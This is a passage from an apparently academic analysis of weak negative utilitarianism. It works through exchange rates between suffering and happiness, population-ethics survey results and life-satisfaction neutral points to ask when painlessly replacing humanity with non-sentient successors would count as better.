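The same thing can happen in the middle of an argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, discusses tiny pleasures that are as intense as pinpricks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* uses them in an example where most people spend fifty years having tiny pains and fifty having tiny pleasures, with two extra pleasures at the end. A classical utilitarian must consider this better for them than a century of feeling nothing followed by one tiny pain. Gustafsson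 responds that anyone who finds this unintuitive may be imagining pleasures that aren't intense enough, since pleasures that really corresponded to the pinpricks would outweigh them. The Center objects that this assumes the classical view. The objection seems right, because if a pleasure has to outweigh a pain before it counts as equally intense, "intensity" no longer refers to how strong the experience feels.

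In a short video replying to Ord, Benthamite proposes a more physical standard. One unit of happiness is the amount in the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the amount in the most suffering brain that could be built from the same number. This defines a ratio without relying on anyone's values, but it equates amounts of matter, and the best experience a given amount of matter can produce may not be as intense as the worst.

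Simmons concludes in *The Quantification of 'Happiness'* that pleasure and pain cannot be measured on the same scale, so utilitarianism has two separate components. On this view, there is no rate at which pleasure offsets pain. Replacing humanity with non-sentient successors would be worse in terms of pleasure and usually better in terms of pain, and a classical utilitarian could not add the two to determine which mattered more.

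### One verdict, several descriptions

Even if there is no value-free scale, people would still disagree about replacement, and Knutsson shows how to describe their disagreement. He imagines six people. Ann suffers terribly, Ben less and Chloe less again, while Dan is mildly happy, Erica happier and Fred happiest. A classical and a weak negative utilitarian can agree on this order and still disagree about how the happiness compares in size with the suffering. The classical utilitarian might say that Fred's happiness is as great as Ann's suffering, while the weak negative utilitarian might say it is only as great as Chloe's. Each can then claim to give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

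His more concrete example compares a depressed person on the verge of suicide with a researcher who has just made the discovery she worked for all her life. One observer says the suffering and the happiness are equal and opposite. Another replies that matching that suffering would take a heroin rush, or perhaps more happiness than any human has felt.

The earlier example of a human future with 100 units of happiness, 20 of suffering and 2 of transition suffering can be rewritten in the same way. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 can keep these figures and apply her weight afterwards, or include the weight when she measures the suffering.

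| | Weight applied afterwards | Weight included in the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Suffering (S) | 20 | 200 |
| Transition suffering (T) | 2 | 20 |
| Exchange rate (w) | 10 | 1 |
| Value if humanity continues | −100 | −100 |
| Value if successors take over | −20 | −20 |
| Break-even rate (w*) | 5.6 | 0.56 |

Replacement is better by 80 on either description, just as it would be after a change of units.

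However, the two descriptions differ on the premise that human lives are net positive. In the left-hand column, the unweighted premise is true, and the person is a weak negative utilitarian. In the right-hand column, there is twice as much suffering as happiness, so the premise is false, and she is by definition a classical utilitarian with a pessimistic view of human life. Ord distinguishes people who give suffering extra weight from people who merely believe there is a great deal of it, but without a factual scale for comparing suffering with happiness, the same person can fit both descriptions.

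Knutsson therefore recommends treating "weak negative" in such cases as a comparative label for someone who tends to judge suffering as more severe, relative to happiness, than other people do. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, also denies that there is a neutral baseline, so one could just as well say that classical utilitarians give extra weight to happiness.

It is easy to count the priority of suffering twice if the exchange rate comes from one source and the figures for happiness and suffering come from another. Someone who measures the suffering in the example as 200, which already includes the extra weight, and then multiplies by 10 will get 2,000. Similarly, a person who rates her own life as barely worth living may already have given her worst days extra weight, and a philosopher who multiplies her suffering again is no longer using her scale.

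### The worse-for-everyone argument

If there is a usable scale, Ord's main objection applies. He measures suffering and happiness by their effect on wellbeing, so everyone who accepts the trade described earlier, 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, is better off by 5. Under weak negative utilitarianism with an exchange rate of 3, the trade still makes things worse, because its value is 10 − 15 = −5. Ord finds the same conflict in ordinary life, for example when someone who is very hungry stays to watch the end of a film. If the enjoyment adds more to her wellbeing than the hunger takes away, staying is good for her but may still be morally bad on this view, even though it affects nobody else.

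Woodard explains the objection with the Pareto principle, under which an outcome cannot be worse if it is better for some people and worse for none. Philosophers often accept that a world where people are better off could be worse in some other way, perhaps because it is less fair. Here, though, nothing else has changed, so the improvement in people's wellbeing itself makes the outcome worse. Woodard calls this objection powerful but not decisive, since other ethical claims that conflict with the principle, including a certain kind of respect for liberty, still have supporters.

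The same argument applies to replacing humanity. Suppose everyone alive can expect another 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and non-sentient AI could painlessly replace them tomorrow. Each person would lose a future worth 5 units to them, and nobody would gain. But a weak negative utilitarian who counts each unit of suffering as heavily as 3 units of happiness must call this an improvement, because on that weighting each future is worth 10 − 15 = −5.

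In some of its replies, the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique questions whether people really make such trades. Ord mentions going to the gym and working hard to afford nicer food, but exercise also prevents ill health, and good food relieves cravings. Knutsson adds that someone who leaves a film early may be frustrated at not knowing how it ended. These people could be accepting some suffering to avoid more of it, which any negative utilitarian can approve of. This weakens the everyday examples but not the trade of 5 for 10, because Ord can stipulate that the 10 units are pure happiness and that nobody would mind missing them.

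The Center also reverses Ord's case. Everyone might strongly prefer to refuse 10 units of intense pleasure that come with 5 units of intense suffering, as measured on the classical utilitarian's own scale. A classical utilitarian would have to say that they should accept. We would need surveys to know how many people would refuse such offers, but the example shows that a classical utilitarian can also override what everyone wants. Ord could reply that his units measure wellbeing, so people who refuse the trade are mistaken about their own good. But if people can be mistaken when they refuse a trade, they can also be mistaken when they accept one, so wanting a trade doesn't prove that it is good for them.

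Another reply divides each person into moments. The person in the moments of suffering does not enjoy the reward, so the Center doubts that the trade is in everyone's interest. Tomasik develops this idea by asking whether the sufferer consents throughout. He describes someone who agrees to ten excruciating minutes for a later reward but who, during the worst half-minute, is overwhelmed and wishes he had never agreed. Tomasik considers the bargain unfair to the person in that half-minute. But he grants that Ord's trade is acceptable, and may even be good, if people endorse it at every moment, including while they suffer. His view accepts Ord's point for mild suffering but still gives extra weight to suffering that people cannot endorse while they are having it.

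The most direct answer is to place the extra weight inside wellbeing. In the thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that pain is worse for a person than an equally intense pleasure is good. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* proposes that this is because pain partly defeats itself, since it motivates us to pursue certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them. If this is right, units of wellbeing already include the extra weight. Trading 5 such units for 10 is then both good for everyone and morally good, so the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears.

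This answer has a drawback, which Brown's figures help to show. Suppose each unit of pain does twice as much harm as a unit of pleasure does good. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth 12 − 16 = −4 to the person living it. That is worse for her than a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain, which is worth −3. If she is glad to have lived the first life, she must be wrong about her own good. A weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering extra weight in what a life is worth to the person living it therefore has to say that fewer lives are good for the people living them than those people suppose. She no longer says that a life can be good for someone and bad for the world.

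### Weighting moments or weighting lives

Another view gives suffering priority without overruling the trades people make within their own lives. Griffin holds that suffering takes a good deal more benefit to justify when the benefit goes to someone else, and he would explain this by justice rather than by a general rule that unhappiness counts more. One could therefore let happiness and suffering cancel one for one within each life, and give extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance. Gustafsson calls this Weak Lifetime Negative Utilitarianism. Bramble (2014) observes in *Whole-Life Welfarism* that few philosophers seem to have noticed how much depends on whether wellbeing is measured at a moment or over a lifetime.

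The choice matters for a life with 10 units of felt happiness and 5 of felt suffering, at an exchange rate of 3.

| Where the extra weight applies | Value for the person | Value for the world |
|---|---|---|
| To suffering, as part of wellbeing | −5 | −5 |
| To suffering, when adding up the value of the world | 5 | −5 |
| To lives that are bad on balance | 5 | 5 |

In a review of Ord's essay, B. Contestabile argues that life-level weighting avoids the worse-for-everyone argument. This is true as long as the same people exist in both outcomes. Life-level weighting leaves the value of a life that is good on balance unchanged and multiplies the value of a bad one by w. The value of a person's life therefore rises whenever her lifetime wellbeing rises, so a change that makes everyone better off can't make the total worse.

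Life-level weighting lets a person's happiness offset her suffering one for one. A life with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering counts the same as a life with 60 units of happiness and no suffering. Under moment-level weighting, with suffering counting three times as much as happiness, the first life is worth −20 and the second 60. Anyone who sides with Tomasik's sufferer in his worst half-minute will think that life-level weighting ignores the suffering that most deserves priority.

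The choice between weighting moments and weighting whole lives also changes the break-even rate. Suppose the transition is painless and there would be two future lives, one with 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the other with 10 of happiness and 40 of suffering. Across all moments, the totals are 70 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, so the break-even rate is 70/60, or about 1.17. If whole lives are weighted instead, the first has a net value of 40 and the second −30, so the rate is 40/30, or about 1.33. Someone with an exchange rate of 1.25 would therefore favour replacement if she weighted moments and oppose it if she weighted lives.

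This is an instance of a general rule. Netting within a life cancels the smaller of its two amounts against an equal part of the larger. In the example, it removes 20 units of happiness and 20 of suffering from one life, and 10 of each from the other. Let M be the total removed from each side, here 30. Happiness falls from H to H − M and suffering from S to S − M. The resulting change in the break-even rate is

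(H − M)/(S − M) − H/S = M(H − S) / (S(S − M)).

If at least one life is bad on balance, S is greater than M, so the denominator is positive. The break-even rate therefore rises whenever H is greater than S, provided that netting cancels anything. In the example it rises by 30 × 10 / (60 × 30), or about 0.17.

If H is smaller than S, netting lowers the break-even rate, but a weak negative utilitarian favours a painless replacement either way, because the break-even rate is below 1 with or without netting and her own exchange rate is above 1. If no life is bad on balance, netting leaves no suffering to receive extra weight, so replacement is a loss at every exchange rate. This holds for a population in which everyone has 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, although moment-level weighting gives that population a break-even rate of only 2.

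The comparison changes if the transition is painful and its suffering falls on the last human generation, whose lives remain good on balance. Life-level weighting then gives this suffering no extra weight, so its break-even rate is (H − M + T)/(S − M), while the moment-level rate is H/(S − T). With 5 units of transition suffering, the two lives in the example have a rate of 1.5 by lives and about 1.27 by moments. The rates are equal when T reaches 30, the amount that netting cancels, and above that the moment-level rate is higher. Someone who weights lives is more reluctant to end the human future, but she also minds a painful transition less if the people who suffer it have had good lives.

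One could also take an intermediate position and net happiness against suffering within each day or year. Woodard imagines a woman called Laila who breaks her arm on a Tuesday. Her day may still be good on balance, and if it isn't, her year may be. Over a longer period, happiness can cancel more of the suffering, so M can only grow or stay the same.

The effect of netting happiness against suffering within each life depends on how the two are distributed. In the "flawed paradise" described earlier, no life contains both, so the break-even rate is 9.9 with or without netting. If the same totals were spread evenly over all hundred people, each would have 9.9 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The break-even rate would still be 9.9 for someone who weighted individual moments, but someone who weighted each life's net total would oppose replacement at any rate, because every life would contain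 more happiness than suffering.

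## What exchange rates people accept

Psychologists and bloggers have asked people how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. The answers range from about 1.5 units of happiness per unit of suffering to no amount being enough. The break-even rate in the earlier example was about 5.6, so people at the low end of this range would oppose replacement and people at the high end would favour it. But not every survey question measures an exchange rate, and some of the highest figures may not reflect one.

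### Worlds of happy and unhappy people

The most detailed evidence comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments with American participants. In study 1a, about half of the 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The average answer was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

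This ratio equals the exchange rate w only if the happiness and the suffering are equally intense, a condition that was not part of the question. A classical utilitarian who thinks torture is three times as intense as falling in love would also answer 75%.

Study 1b used a scale to try to specify the intensities. On this scale, −100 was the worst suffering imaginable, 0 was neutral and +100 was the greatest bliss imaginable, while −1 and +1 were very mild suffering and happiness. Each of the 356 participants saw one of four pairings. The last column of the table shows the exchange rate that follows if mild means 1 and extreme 100.

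| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Happy people per unhappy person | Exchange rate on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | 162 |

A classical utilitarian who read the scale literally would want 100 mildly happy people for each extremely unhappy one, or 99% of people happy, but participants accepted 82%. She would also accept a world in which 1% of people were extremely happy and the rest were mildly unhappy, but participants wanted 62% to be happy. It is hard to believe that anyone's exchange rate changes from 0.045 to 162 between these cases. More likely, participants did not multiply the number of people by the intensity of their experiences, and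 many wanted a comfortable majority to be happy.

Study 1c is the best measure of w because the researchers told its 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. They described both as mild and said that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together exactly neutral. The half who judged a world of happy and unhappy people, as in study 1a, still wanted an average of 61.8% of people to be happy, a ratio of about 1.6. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of all participants answered either 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would. Only about 20% gave those answers in the mild pairing of study 1b, where participants weren't told that the intensities were equal. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people probably give suffering extra moral weight and also tend to imagine it as more intense.

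The other half of the participants in studies 1a and 1c considered a world where everyone has the same mixture of happiness and suffering. If happiness and suffering were equally intense, someone who gave extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance would want just over half of each person's time to be happy. Participants wanted 75.0% in study 1a and 60.4% in study 1c, almost the same as for a divided population. They seem to have given extra weight to suffering even within a good life, as moment-level weighting does. But Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may find a population hard to judge and so imagine a single life with the same mixture, which would also make the two groups' answers match.

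The 60.4% figure is some evidence that people other than philosophers would accept Ord's worse-for-everyone cases. Participants in study 1c had agreed that the people in question would consider slightly more happiness than suffering better than nothing. If such a person is happy 55% of the time, her life is good by her own standards but not by the average participant's.

### Buttons, a genie and Hell

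People demand far more happiness when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study with 14 participants, which Rozin and Royzman mention in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*. Participants could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other, it would give ten people a minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When participants were asked how much pleasure would change their minds in the first version, nobody named less than 800 minutes. In the second, all but one said that no number of people would be enough.

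Caviola's team found a similar increase in their own pilot study of 172 people. Participants imagined a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy, and said how high X would have to be for them to push it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers.

In a 2015 survey published on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik asked people to imagine a genie who would give them extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life if they first burned in petrol for one minute. Almost half of the 99 respondents said they would refuse no matter how many years they got. Among the other possible answers, the highest range was 15 to a trillion trillion trillion years. Even 15 years is nearly 8 million minutes of life for one minute of burning, although w would be much lower than 8 million if burning is thousands of times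 as intense as an ordinary happy minute.

Tomasik cautions that some respondents may have distrusted the genie or expected to keep their burns, and that the enormous numbers among the options may have influenced their choices. He adds that people may care less about the distant future, or may not want a longer life at all.

Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) covers 1,090 of the blog's social media followers, who were asked to consider only their own happiness. One question asked what chance of going to Heaven they would need to prefer a world with both Heaven and Hell to one where death ends in oblivion. Oblivion contains no happiness or suffering, so it stands in for the world of non-sentient machines. If Hell is as bad as Heaven is good, someone who needs a 75% chance of Heaven has an exchange rate of 3. But 320 people demanded certainty, which no finite rate can explain, and 69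 would accept certain damnation. Those 69 presumably had a milder Hell in mind, or thought any existence was better than none.

People also answered questions about whether they would rather die immediately than work 16 hours a day as a cashier for the rest of their lives, and whether they preferred ten happy years to a long unhappy life. Their answers were only weakly correlated. The correlations would probably be stronger if each person applied a single exchange rate everywhere, but disagreement about how bad each life would be could also explain the weak correlations.

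### Why the answers differ so much

Intensity explains part of the range. The ratio in study 1b was about 1.8 for mild states and 2.6 for extreme ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Burning alive is also much easier to picture than level −100 on a scale. A person could have an exchange rate of 1.5 for mild suffering and refuse any trade that involves burning, much like Anna in Althaus's example, whose rate depends on the type of suffering.

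Responsibility for the outcome probably matters too. Caviola and colleagues distinguish judging that a world is good from being willing to create it. They compare this with the trolley problem, where many people refuse to kill one person to save five even though they prefer the outcome in which five survive. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, considers this explanation for the ratio of 100 but points out that participants still accepted the trade when there were 1,000 happy people. He suggests that people who imagine themselves as designers of a world feel more empathy for those who will suffer in it.

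The question format may also have contributed. To express a ratio of 100, a participant answering with a percentage would have to write 99%, which looks extreme, while one answering a question about 10 people could easily write 1,000.

If the high figures come from a reluctance to cause harm, they should not be used as exchange rates in the break-even test, because that test compares outcomes. Someone who refuses to create a world with suffering in it may be just as unwilling to press a button that ends humanity. Putting w = 100 into the formula would treat her reluctance to act as a reason for replacement, when it is a reason against it.

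The surveys give little support to the idea, suggested by Griffin's appeal to justice, that people would accept more suffering for themselves than they would impose on others. Almost half refused the genie's offer, even though it affects only the person who accepts it. However, no survey tested the same trade both for oneself and for others, so a difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Large numbers cause a further difficulty. In study 3a, 789 people compared civilisations that differed only in size, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller) to 7 (strong preference for the larger).

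| Comparison | Everyone happy | Everyone neutral | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

At the largest population size, participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* treats this as evidence that most people care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one, and that this difference may be even greater on an astronomical scale. If so, their exchange rate would rise with the size of the future, and a rate based on a world of 1,000 people would be too low for a much larger one.

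But the ratings for neutral populations also fell, which suggests that participants disliked very large civilisations regardless of how happy the people in them were. Several mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled out overpopulation. At the largest size, participants still rated happy populations 0.23 points higher than neutral ones, and unhappy populations 1.16 points lower. Their preference for fewer happy people therefore doesn't show that they had stopped valuing additional happiness.

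Nobody can picture a trillion years of happiness, so "no amount" may sometimes mean "more than I can imagine". A person who means it literally holds a lexical-threshold view, but a weak negative utilitarian with an exchange rate of a billion to one would choose the same answer on most surveys.

### Symmetric answers and other doubts

The extra weight for suffering disappeared when Caviola's team asked about adding one person. In study 2a, 157 people rated the effect of adding a happy person (+100) or an unhappy person (−100) to a world of a million neutral people, with 4 meaning no change. The ratings were 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy person, almost equally far from 4. Study 2b found the same symmetry with 369 people, whether the world was empty or already had ten billion inhabitants. These results also bear on the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a happy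 life does not improve the world. William MacAskill cited the symmetric result in a book, but *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that other findings in the same research point the other way.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from the population that results. A seven-point scale also measures ratios poorly, because someone could call the happy addition "much better" and the unhappy one "much worse" and still want three happy people to make up for one unhappy person.

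The economist Stijn Bruers has a different explanation. He reviewed the research for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of academic work. Bruers (2025), *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that the two sets of results seem contradictory. According to Reinstein's overview for The Unjournal, Bruers suspects that the words "overall positive" affected the answers. People might want a clear majority of happy inhabitants before calling a world positive, and an equally clear majority of unhappy ones before calling it negative. They would then answer 75% to both questions while weighing happiness and suffering equally. Nobody in studies 1a to 1c answered the reversed question, so this explanation cannot be ruled out. However, the question defined "positive" as better to exist than not, so participants who took the definition seriously would have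 less reason to treat a wide range of worlds as neither positive nor negative.

The second reviewer, an anonymous economist, argues in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that the utilitarian framework leaves out important parts of human flourishing and makes the studies less valid. According to Reinstein, this reviewer also doubts that people who have never had to choose between populations are reporting moral intuitions, since they might be answering more or less at random or saying what they think is appropriate. The reviewer also objects to statements about what "people believe", because an average of different moral positions may be one that nobody holds.

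That objection is especially serious for exchange rates. Suppose one participant answers 51% and another 99%. Their average answer, 75%, corresponds to an exchange rate of 3, but their own rates are about 1 and 99. In the example with a break-even rate of 5.6, a participant favours replacement if she answers more than about 85%. The average answer in study 1a was well below this, but the standard deviation was 17 percentage points, so a sizeable minority may have answered above it.

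One reviewer, Bruers, nevertheless rated the work highly, and the other was moderately favourable (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). Reinstein calls it a strong start that needs replication in other countries and with other wordings, but he searched for follow-up studies and found none. Contestabile expects the true rates to be higher, because Americans who take online surveys live fairly comfortably and may underestimate how bad severe suffering is.

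### What popular rates can settle

A survey can't show that an exchange rate is correct, because most people could give suffering too much or too little weight. Rozin and Royzman propose that humans and other animals have a general bias toward negative things. Caviola's team suggest this bias evolved because failing to avoid a danger can be fatal, while missing an opportunity seldom is. This could explain why suffering feels more intense than happiness, or why people give it more weight even at equal intensity, but it wouldn't show whether they are right to do so.

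Some answers were also hard to defend. In study 3d, participants compared a world of 1,000 people at level −100 with a world that had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the second world even though it contains nearly twice as much suffering, apparently because its average was better. In study 3b, fewer than half recognised that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40 have the same total happiness. The break-even test depends on totals, so people who judge by averages are not using it, whatever their exchange rate. When the researchers asked participants to think carefully instead of following their first reaction, they judged somewhat more by totals.

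The surveys are more useful for showing which weak negative views are common. When people judge worlds without having to create them, their average answers correspond to exchange rates of roughly 1.5 to 3, and many people weigh happiness and suffering about equally. Much higher rates appear mainly when people must cause the suffering or imagine extreme pain in vivid detail. A weak negative utilitarian with a rate between 1.5 and 3 would favour replacement only if the human future held fewer units of happiness than that for each unit of suffering that replacement would prevent on balance.

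## How many human lives are good on balance

Most of the evidence about happiness and suffering worldwide comes from one survey question. Each year, the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people in each of roughly 150 countries to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. They then say which step they are on now. Researchers call this the Cantril ladder, after Hadley Cantril, who published it in 1965.

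Countries' average answers for 2023–2025 range from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan, according to *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the latest ranking in the annual World Happiness Report.

None of these numbers shows whether a life is good or bad for the person living it, because the question describes only the two ends of the ladder. Someone on step 3 may have a good life if the ladder runs from dull to wonderful, and someone on step 7 may have a bad one if it runs from constant torture to merely pleasant. To count good lives, a researcher has to choose a neutral point, and the count depends heavily on that choice. Of the 147 ranked countries, only Afghanistan has an average below a neutral point of 2, but 46 countries fall below a neutral point of 5 and 76 fall below 6.

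### Where people put the neutral point

One way to choose a neutral point is to ask people where it lies. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026), a review for the wellbeing research organisation Happier Lives Institute, collects eight estimates from earlier surveys. On a scale from 0 to 10, they range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more.

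| Neutral point | What people had to judge | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | The ladder step at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya |
| 1.26 | The level of life satisfaction at which life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK |
| 2.00 | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75 people in the UK |
| 2.39 | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK |
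| 2.49 | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35 people, probably in the UK |
| 2.54 | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK |
| 5.30 | The level at which they would be as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK |
| 6.05 | The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101 people, probably in the UK |

The estimates fall into two groups. When people compare life with death or non-existence, the neutral point is usually about 2 or lower, and never above 2.54. When they consider the balance of satisfaction, or what would be acceptable for another year, it is above 5. The average of 2.82 lies between the two groups, so it doesn't describe a typical answer to any of the questions. It would fall to 1.87 without the two high estimates, and rise if researchers ran more surveys about satisfaction.

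Two of the estimates come from the same pilot study. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people in the UK where they would be on a life satisfaction scale if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied. Almost 70% chose 5, and the average was 5.30. The researchers also asked 79 of them at what level their life would stop being worth living, leaving aside any effects on other people. The average was 1.26, but 48% chose 0 and another 22% chose 1. If the neutral point is 0, nobody can report a bad life, because the scale has no lower number.

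Most participants seem to think that a person can be very dissatisfied with her life and still have good reason to go on living. Samuelsson and colleagues consider several explanations. Participants may care more about happiness than satisfaction, and may expect to be fairly happy even if dissatisfied. They may have imagined a bad period that would end, or counted the effects on their families despite the instructions. They may also have felt it wrong to call a life not worth living unless it is truly miserable. For these reasons, the researchers don't know whether 1.3 is a valid estimate.

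Philosophical arguments don't settle where the neutral point is either. A neutral point of 5 seems natural because it is halfway up the scale, but many people worldwide report a lower number. As Dupret and Plant note, extending their lives would then be bad. This objection to 5 is weaker than it looks, because an unwelcome conclusion about millions of lives is not evidence that those lives are good. A neutral point of 0 implies that even a life of constant agony can't be bad. A point in between avoids both results but is hard to justify on principle.

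Economists face the same difficulty when they value life-saving programmes. They measure benefits in WELLBYs, each equal to one point on a ten-point wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Dupret and Plant consider a woman who, if saved, would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving her is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, but (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2.

They also suggest that the right neutral point depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists think wellbeing is happiness, so for them the neutral point is where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, which might be 5 on a happiness scale. Someone who thinks wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life can let people decide for themselves where the neutral point is. The two approaches may agree, because people who put the neutral point at 2 on a satisfaction scale may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy at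 that level.

### From ladder steps to break-even rates

Turning neutral points into break-even rates requires knowing what share of people are on each step. Contestabile lists the percentages from the chart in the World Happiness Report (2012), which combines Gallup's surveys from 2005 to mid-2011 and weights each country by its population aged 15 and over.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
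|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Suppose the neutral point is 2. A person on step 7 then has 5 units of happiness a year, and a person on step 0 has 2 units of suffering. About 1.7% of people are two steps below neutral and 2.5% are one step below, so S for a hundred people is 1.7 × 2 + 2.5 × 1 = 5.9. The distances of everyone above neutral add up to an H of 339.1. If the transition is painless, the break-even rate is 339.1/5.9, or about 57.

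This is life-level weighting, because each person gets a single number, in which her happiness already offsets her suffering. It also assumes that future human lives would be distributed over the ladder as they were in the surveys. The break-even rates below were calculated for this report from the percentages above and do not appear in Contestabile or the World Happiness Report. H and S are WELLBYs per hundred people per year. The last column lists which of four exchange rates (1.5, 3, 10 and 100) would favour replacement.

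| Neutral point | People below it | H | S | Break-even rate (w*) | Rates that favour replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.7% | 478.2 | 0.95 | 502 | None |
| 1 | 1.7% | 434.9 | 1.7 | 256 | None |
| 2 | 4.2% | 339.1 | 5.9 | 57 | 100 |
| 2.82 | 8.9% | 264.4 | 13.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 18.4% | 166.4 | 33.2 | 5.0 | 10, 100 |
| 5 | 30.9% | 97.3 | 64.1 | 1.52 | 3, 10, 100 |
| 5.30 | 57.1% | 84.4 | 81.2 | 1.04 | All four |
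| 6.05 | 71.8% | 53.0 | 124.8 | 0.42 | All four |

The rates of 1.5 and 3 are roughly the ends of the range that Caviola and colleagues found when people judged whole worlds. Someone in that range would oppose replacement if the neutral point were 4 or lower. At a neutral point of 5, a person with a rate of 3 would favour replacement, while a person with a rate of 1.5 would narrowly oppose it, since 97.3 − 1.5 × 64.1 is about 1. At 6.05, even a classical utilitarian would favour replacement, because there would be more suffering than happiness. A person with a rate of 100 would oppose it only if the neutral point were below about 1.5.

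The break-even rate is so sensitive because moving the neutral point changes H and S in opposite directions. When the neutral point falls from 5 to 2, H becomes about 3.5 times as large and S shrinks to less than a tenth of its size. By comparison, the disagreement between people with rates of 1.5 and 10 is modest. Two people with the same moral view can easily reach opposite verdicts because one thinks life on step 4 is good and the other thinks it is bad.

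Newer surveys probably wouldn't change the picture much. Helliwell, Layard and Sachs (2016), in *World Happiness Report 2016*, give an average of 5.35 for 2012–2015, almost the same as the 5.33 in the earlier data. But the spread of answers was larger, with a standard deviation of 2.24 compared with 2.12. This matters because the average fixes only the difference between H and S. For a hundred people, H − S is 100 times the distance from the neutral point N to the average step m, so

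w* = H/S = 1 + 100(m − N)/S.

If the average is above neutral and doesn't change, a wider spread means more suffering at the bottom and a lower break-even rate. Stretching the earlier distribution to match the later average and spread lowers the break-even rate from 20 to about 18 if the neutral point is 2.82, and leaves it at 1.5 if the neutral point is 5. This adjustment is rough, since it pushes the lowest answers slightly below the bottom of the ladder. According to Contestabile, the world average fell to 5.1 by 2019 and was back to 5.4 in 2023–2025.

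Some of the break-even rates in the table may be too low. The neutral point of 5.30 comes from a question about life satisfaction, and people tend to give higher numbers for satisfaction than for the ladder. Contestabile puts the difference at about half a point for the same respondents. A neutral point of 5.30 for satisfaction might therefore correspond to about 4.8 on the ladder, which would raise the break-even rate from 1.04 to about 1.9.

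The ladder also records only one moment in a person's life. A person on step 2 after a bereavement may be on step 6 a few years later, and someone who applies the weights to whole lives would let the good years make up for the bad one. That would raise the break-even rate wherever H is greater than S.

### MacAskill's 10%

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill tentatively suggests that about 10% of the world's people have lives with below-neutral wellbeing. *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo, 2022) quotes the passage. At the time, MacAskill knew of only two small studies of the neutral point. One put it at 0.6 in Ghana and Kenya, and a British one put it between 1 and 2.

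Those neutral points alone imply fewer bad lives, since only 1.7% of people stood on step 0 and 4.2% on steps 0 and 1. But MacAskill also considered surveys that ask people whether they are happy, and experience sampling, which asks them at random times how they feel. Getting close to 10% from the ladder requires counting everyone on steps 0 to 2, who make up 8.9%. That fits any neutral point above 2 and no higher than 3, which puts the break-even rate between 17 and 57. So if MacAskill is about right, and the ladder is a fair guide to how good or bad these lives are, an exchange rate of 10 would not be enough to favour replacement.

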